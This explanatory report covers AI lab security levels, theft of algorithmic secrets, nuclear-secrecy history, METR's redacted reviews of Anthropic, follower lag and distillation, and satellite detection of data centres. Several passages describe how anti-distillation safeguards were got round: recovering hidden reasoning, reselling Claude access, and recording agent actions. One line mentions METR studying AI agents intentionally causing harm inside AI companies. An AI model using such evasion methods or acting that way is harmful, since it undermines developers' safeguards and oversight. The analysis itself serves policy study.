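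| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | How the company divides up its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | No special divisions |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | up to $1 million | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitoring |
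| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

A disloyal employee has far less money than a criminal group but starts with much more access. The goals for levels 1 to 4 describe systems that can "likely" stop the attacker, while the goal for level 5 describes a system that someone could plausibly claim can do so.

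The last column describes compartmentalisation, which the study treats as the central principle. A company can divide up its insights so that a single thief, careless employee or stolen password exposes only some of them. It can't lock them all in one place, because people need them for their work.

The study illustrates this with an imaginary company, where a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the recipe team sends a summary instead. At level 3, the summary leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the researcher's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify the source of a leak.

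At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through administrators who may not see technical content. Two members of the recipe team write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Answering a question, which once took a minute, now involves at least six people.

### What the highest levels would cost

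Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many AI companies may already follow, and level 3 resembles the security of a defence contractor. Level 4 would change daily life at a research company. Staff could not use wireless internet or bring outside devices into secure areas. They would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and take compulsory holidays, during which colleagues might discover irregularities in their work. They could work remotely only from approved fixed sites, and might have their bags searched when leaving a secure area. The company would also have to give up AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers, though this would be easier for a laboratory with its own models.

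Level 5 rules out remote work on insights and might require some staff to live on or next to the site. People in the most sensitive compartments could work in only one, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Only people with security clearance from a single country could access some insights, but American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The buildings and clearances could take years to arrange and would probably require government help.

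The experts largely agreed about compartments, insider threats and the basic measures at levels 1 and 2, but disagreed about physical protection. Participants with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The most controversial measures were those that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Supporters of strict security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and its critics generally accepted that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the cost. RAND leaves that decision to each company and does not estimate how much research would slow down at any level, although the decision depends heavily on this figure.

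### Whether secrets are worth more than chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for accepting this drawback in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) each year. At that rate, a country's two-year lead in algorithms is equivalent to having 10 times the compute, and a four-year lead to having 100 times. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's algorithmic progress would cancel them out.

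Aschenbrenner also argued that some inventions have no substitute. He expected developers to run short of useful text from the web, after which extra compute alone would no longer produce better models. A country without the methods for getting past that limit could not make further progress, however many chips it had. These methods were already under development, so he thought they needed protection years before the weights of any future AGI did.

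Aschenbrenner thought such secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to them in 2024, but for any one breakthrough, probably only dozens at a given laboratory needed the important details. Quantitative trading firms manage to protect ideas that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. Security would slow research, but he argued that a country does better at 90% of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen.

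Strict security makes most sense against a rival that depends on leaks, and may be worse than none against an equally good research team. Suppose a company's algorithms improve threefold a year and a rival copies every advance after three months. The company's lead is then a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3. If strict security delays the copying to twelve months and slows research by 10%, the lead grows to 3^0.9, or about 2.7. Even if security halves the speed of research, the lead is still about 1.7. But if the rival makes its own discoveries at the original speed, a company that has halved its pace falls behind by a factor of about 1.7 after a year.

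The opposing view is that ideas are only a small part of what it takes to build a strong model. Developers also need chips, data and engineers with tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice that can't be fully written down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept part of this argument, pointing out that a stolen model works immediately, whereas a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. But the thief could sell the recipe to a richer developer, and someone who can use it gains more than from a stolen model because the same method can improve every later model.

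People on either side can cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its models of late 2024 and early 2025 matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. But its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so the company that developed these efficient methods could afford a great many experiments.

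Employees take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, so relying on it does not make leaks harmless. A leaked document gives a rival the idea, but a new employee can also explain why earlier attempts failed. California, where several leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. If tacit skill matters most, companies should worry more about losing employees than losing files, and much of level 4 addresses the smaller risk.

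A single stolen idea is probably of little use to a small group but very useful to a close rival with plenty of chips. Such a rival is also the most likely to find the idea on its own.

### The nuclear record

The history of nuclear weapons allows a rough test of these arguments, since historians know fairly well what leaked and when each country succeeded. Early attempts at secrecy failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish research on splitting uranium atoms. Situational Awareness quotes an account in which Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never become secret. A French team refused Szilard's request and in April published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

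Attempts at secrecy were more successful from 1940. Enrico Fermi's measurements that autumn suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested a less pure sample and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so the German project relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Aschenbrenner uses this episode to argue that secrecy came just in time. Secrecy may have mattered less than he suggests, because at least one German physicist suspected impurities in the graphite, and Germany always gave its project far fewer resources than the American one had.

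The lack of published papers also hinted at the secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American research on fission had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

Soviet spies then obtained detailed plans from inside the American project, and the Soviet Union tested a near copy of an American bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that the country could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, one of the most successful thefts of technical secrets in history saved about two or three years. The Soviet project also had to find uranium and build reactors, and the stolen plans helped much less with that work.

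If knowledge had been the main obstacle, later countries should have needed less time than the first. They needed more.

| Country | Approximate start of full effort | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1942 | July 1945 | 2.9 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.2 |
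| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 |

All four followers knew that a bomb was possible, and Britain had sent scientists to work on the American one. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that such delays show how much weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. Money explains the delays at least as well, because the United States spent far more than its followers could.

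Knowing that something can be done helps people work out the ideas behind it. In August 1945 Britain was secretly recording German physicists it had captured. One of them, Werner Heisenberg, at first doubted the news of Hiroshima, but within about a week he gave the others a roughly correct explanation of how the bomb worked. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret research to design a nuclear bomb, and they produced a credible design in under three years. They did not have to make the nuclear material, which was the harder part for most countries.

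The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to competition between leading AI companies. It depended on one compact idea, and the countries looking for it already had materials, laboratories and experienced staff. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not find a workable hydrogen bomb design for years. According to Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the project, a colleague proposed the right design in April 1967, but the proposal received little attention until a British official hinted that autumn that it was correct. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, without such help as far as anyone knows.

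A hint can therefore greatly help a group that has everything else, even if it only shows the group which of its own ideas to pursue. AI companies give such hints whenever they release a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. OpenAI kept its training method private when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

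Secrecy about nuclear weapons delayed determined states by a few years at most, and those states also had to build enormous factories. AI companies need chips instead, which several rivals already have, and they can test many ideas in days, so AI secrets will probably not last as long as nuclear ones did. But AI develops faster, so even a delay of several months can matter.

### What laboratories withhold

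AI companies used to publish most of their methods, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. *Situational Awareness* notes that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by 2024. Anthropic has also withheld the research behind the gains of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. Without the research, outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from one new method that rivals might soon find or from many small improvements.

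The best-documented case is METR's November assessment of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models, interviewed about 15 employees, and gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

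Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

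The safety argument is reasonable if the details would help rivals, which depends on who is right in the dispute about ideas and tacit skill. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its commercial lead and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider can't tell which of the missing passages would help a competitor build a dangerous model and which would only embarrass the company or help a competitor make money. Competitors may have learned something useful from the headline result alone, since it shows that a company can roughly double its pace.

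Secrecy considerably weakens outside scrutiny. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, along with a private version. METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. Someone who read only the public report would have had little chance of discovering this.

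The problem predates these two reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's study of the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none could edit the conclusions.

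Infobae reports that METR concedes the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything would have let other experts debate the hidden evidence, but it would not have settled the matter. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the most useful evidence for judging how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is.

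One solution is to give more people access without publishing the material. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and suggests that Congress ask for the full report. Either approach lets more people learn the secrets, which by RAND's reasoning makes a leak more likely. But a few trusted readers are a small addition to the many employees who already know them.

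Companies could also publish more results without the methods behind them. For example, Davidson requested a test of new methods at the previous year's scale. Companies could publish the result, a single number, to show outsiders how fast algorithms are improving without showing rivals how to improve their own.

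## How quickly rivals catch up

Outsiders can't see how well AI companies keep their secrets, but they can see how long rivals take to match a new model. Follower lag, the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and a rival matching it, is usually a few months. It should be years if the leaders' advances depended on methods that nobody else could learn or work out.

How quickly rivals catch up is only indirect evidence about secrecy. A rival with too few chips would trail even if it knew every secret, and one with enough chips and good researchers might match a model without learning anything from its maker. Release dates also affect the measured gap, because outsiders can usually date a capability only from the model's release.

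### Current lags

Since 2023, every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The real gap is probably larger, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to correct for this, based on a personal estimate, which brings the average gap to nine months.

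Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers also compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This average and the seven-month figure cover different periods and models, so they don't conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, its estimate was six to ten months.

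The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

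The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so figures from release day show it at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a better open model takes four months from that release to appear, the lag will reach 184 days, with an average of 124 days, or about four months, over the period.

Ergo shows that chips alone don't determine the lag. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Yet Amazon's open model was further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon rents many of its chips to customers, and it may not have put its best work into a model it gives away.

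The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. The lag also varies by subject. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it.

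The gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of software task they can complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean that closed models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

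All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. The follower may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level if its own progress slows. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and American companies resist being copied.

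### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to work out how much of the lag comes from compute and how much distillation removes. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both describe the calculation. It starts from an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capability has risen with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

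The institute then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, based on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's outputs. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to the one Epoch AI observes.

The numbers fit a simple formula. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, and the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. Then

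lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

With R = 16, a lead of 13 months implies that G is about 13. The report's earlier figures give a similar value of 12, from fourfold yearly growth in training compute multiplied by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. At G = 13, each halving of the compute gap removes about 3.2 months of lag. 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would halve the gap twice.

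The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms on any given date. If the follower's algorithms were six months behind, the lead would be about 2.6 months longer. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lead from compute and algorithms, in months | Lead left after distillation, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (R = 16, G = 13, distillation worth 4× compute) | 13.0 | 6.5 |
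| Compute advantage is 8× | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute advantage is 32× | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Effective compute grows 24× a year | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| Distillation is worth 2× compute | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Distillation is worth 8× compute | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Follower's algorithms are six months behind | 15.6 | 9.1 |

The compute ratio is a weak point, because a laboratory's total compute isn't the same as the compute used to train its best model. A company short of chips can still do one large training run if it leaves fewer chips for experiments and customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point about export controls, which affect a whole industry more than any single run. Epoch AI's rough estimates for 2025 put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 16 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.4 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Without distillation, the formula gives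 a lead of seven months for a ratio of 4.4.

The value of distillation is at least as uncertain. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This large gain is hard to convert into months of progress for a much bigger model across many subjects.

The agreement between the calculated lag and the observed one is therefore weaker support than it looks. If the true lag is nine months, as ChinaTalk thinks, distillation and every other form of catching up can account for only four of the 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects that these together recover somewhat more than 6.5 months. Both estimates can be right only if Chinese companies would be more than 15 months behind without them. That is possible if the best methods help mainly in large training runs, because a small compute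 budget then sets a follower back more than the compute ratio implies.

The catch-up rates estimated earlier provide a rough check on the observed lag. If the compute needed to match an existing capability falls ten- to twentyfold a year, and a follower starts with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and quadruples its own each year, the follower should catch up in about eight to nine months. This is close to the observed lag. The rates include the benefits of distillation but don't show how much of the catching up is due to it.

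Chinese companies might instead be closing the gap by finding better algorithms. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho's argument that there is no obvious reason why companies with little compute would make discoveries faster than companies that can run more experiments. DeepSeek has made important advances in efficiency, but it publishes them, so American companies can use them too.

### How distillation helps

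Distillation has become more valuable as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on a stronger model's successful answers avoids much of the compute that reinforcement learning uses on failed attempts.

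*Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) notes that the follower's gains depend on how many answers it can collect and how much compute it has to train on them. Chinese companies have collected many answers. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models. In September, it reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months, including 151 million from Alibaba.

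These figures come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But there is independent evidence that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Much of it transfers selected skills to smaller, cheaper models, which does less to close the gap with frontier models.

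Some developers think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post written at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. According to the post, the large gains come afterwards, when the developer runs its own reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The post adds that Chinese companies could hire experts to write training data, and probably distill because it is cheaper and less trouble. If so, a company that lost access to American models would have higher costs but could replace much of what it lost.

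This disagreement matters for the 6.5-month figure. If imitation transfers most of what the stronger model learned, losing the ability to imitate could nearly double the Chinese lag, as the policy researcher Saif Khan estimates. If imitation only prepares a model for its own reinforcement learning, the lag would grow by less.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. His reported reasons included avoiding angering the White House and his view that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake it. If the ban holds and ByteDance's models keep pace with those of Chinese rivals that still distill, distillation probably matters less than the institute estimates.

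### Defences against distillation

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy. Both now hide the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and use automated classifiers to detect attempts at bulk extraction. After someone found a way in August to recover the hidden text, both companies also began checking any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them.

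Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

Both companies have an interest in reporting success. OpenAI's figure covers only the attacks its testers tried, and Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. Even a 99% cut would have left 1.8 million of the 180 million messages, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But a message may be less useful than a carefully prepared example, and matching a frontier model takes far more data.

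Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions, even though they were not the original reasoning.

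Hiding a model's reasoning does more to stop rivals from copying its mathematical ability than its programming ability. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, most of what a student model could learn is in the steps that led to it. When Claude works as a programming agent, it opens files, changes code and runs tests, and many of these actions happen on the customer's own computer. Anthropic can't hide these actions without making the product useless. A rival can record them, train on the attempts whose code passes the tests, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

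Chinese companies seem to have concentrated on this kind of work. The developer MiniMax, which focused on programming agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Alibaba's later campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. Programming is also the skill that AI research needs most, so the defences are weakest against the copying that could most speed up a rival's own progress.

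### Other ways to follow

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Followers also benefit from published research, former employees of leading companies, cheaper training materials and theft.

Published research helps everyone, so it doesn't necessarily close a gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that an innovation lets a poorer laboratory catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps richer rivals. If both can train ten times more efficiently, the one with 16 times the compute still has 16 times the effective compute. Learning a leader's private method does more to close the gap, because it removes one of the leader's advantages. Such methods can spread through gossip and staff moves, but nobody has measured how many months this saves rivals.

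Training materials are easier to understand because they have a price. Leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. Specialist suppliers sell the newest ones at a premium, then often sell them to more customers for much less a few months later. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical laboratories that are identical except that one waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else. The savings are worth less to a company that can't buy more chips because of export controls, but it could use them to hire staff or commission its own data.

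Theft is hardest to see in the figures. A stolen method might shorten a rival's lag without anyone knowing why. Someone who stole a model's weights might never release the model, in which case a comparison of public models would miss the theft.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of a secret method quickly reaching a rival. OpenAI released previews of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but it kept the training details private and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights and training method. DeepSeek's chatbot was also the first consumer chatbot to show the full chain of reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

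The interval was 130 days, the same lag that Raschka finds for R1. But DeepSeek had matched only the early versions of o1. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full o1, which OpenAI released in December. DeepSeek's May 2025 update scored 142, close to the full o1. In July, about seven months after the full o1 came out, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145. These scores have margins of error of a few points.

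*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post that uses a different set of tasks, finds that open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release, so R1 is close to a best case for followers. The basic idea spread in four months or less, but matching the finished product took longer.

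Nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly how much it worked out alone. Researchers learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look, which may have saved them from trying many worse ideas. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. When several companies are close to the same discovery, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it. Once R1 was public, other developers could read DeepSeek's paper and train on R1's visible reasoning, so they didn't need to rediscover the method or steal it.

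A similar thing happened in biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes with high accuracy. According to Epoch AI, academic researchers nearly matched its performance within about seven months. Knowing that the problem could be solved probably encouraged them.

### Discovery without copying

Two companies sometimes make similar discoveries before either has announced a result. In a joint statement in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

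This is a limited example. The statement doesn't establish that the two companies found the same weaknesses or used the same approach. The findings concern cryptography, which has a large public literature, and a better way to train AI might be harder to find independently. Anthropic and OpenAI are also close rivals with strong models and ample compute, so their experience is little evidence of how quickly a small laboratory, or one that is a year behind, could catch up.

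Still, secrecy at one company did not stop another from making a similar discovery at about the same time. If the discoveries came mainly from the models' general ability, other developers may repeat them once their own models are equally strong. Withholding the methods would then delay a rival by roughly its follower lag, plus however long the leaders had used their models before release.

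## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

Hiding an AI project is a different problem from hiding the method it uses, because a method can exist entirely in people's heads, while a project needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff. OpenAI kept o1's training method private while selling access to the model. Conversely, a government could run well-known methods in a secret data centre.

A rival state may learn of a secret project long before the public does. The public relies on company announcements, journalists, leaks and commercial satellite images. A rival state has all of these, plus spies, intercepted communications and its own satellites. A company can keep a new model from the public for months by not announcing it, but a state that secretly breaks an agreement has to hide from professionals searching for violations.

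### The traces a project leaves

A large AI project can be detected earliest through its chips, because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international agreements on AI, notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

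Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which would probably be much smaller because the missing chips presumably have many owners.

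Chips use a lot of power when running and turn nearly all of it into heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory when seen from above: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

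A hidden project could also be detected through the people it needs. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could search financial records for signs of hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them. It also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project. Agencies have used similar methods to look for secret weapons programmes, with some successes and at least one false alarm, over Iraq in 2003. There will be less of this evidence to find if AI systems take over more of the research.

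### Measuring Huawei's data center from above

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn about a data center from a distance. It reconstructs the history of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, building by building, mainly from satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025, Building 1 was complete, and coloured smears over some of its cooling fans suggested that the fans were turning.

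In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet fully working. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 was running by August. A local government notice recorded a completion filing for Building 2 in late September. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers and estimated that the building would open in December.

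Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI then estimated computing power by measuring the cooling equipment, working out how much heat it could remove, and inferring the electrical power from that. The cooling at four buildings could handle 286 MW. Epoch AI also uses a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, which would lower the figure to about 217 MW, close to its projection of 216 MW once all four buildings are running. It used the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW) as a rough check.

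Epoch AI then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. In August, Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian news report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

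PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that Epoch AI is 80% confident that a site's true capacity is between 66% and 150% of Epoch's estimate. For Horinger, that would mean 53,000 to 122,000 H100-equivalents. This range is based on work on American sites, so it may be too narrow for a Chinese one.

Even so, the method can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt (1,000 MW), but satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, as ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reports.

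But Huawei had announced the Horinger project, so Epoch AI knew where to look. The case is evidence that outsiders can measure a known site, but it provides little evidence about whether they would find a secret one. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's researchers concede that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much.

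### The chance of finding a hidden data center

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the chance of detection changes with a site's size. They use a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The main reason for the cut-off is cooling. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but its large cooling towers or chillers are very unusual on a building of that size. Smaller sites use the same sort of equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more places have similar demand.

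The last column of the table shows how much calculation each site could do in 100 days, assuming the same useful speed per chip as in the earlier example (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second).

| H100-equivalents | Power | Estimated number of data centers at least this large | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 |

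A site at the 10 MW limit could complete a third of the earlier 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, and all of it in under ten months. Satellites are therefore much better at finding the largest projects than at ruling out training runs of that size.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They don't give a probability for this. The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

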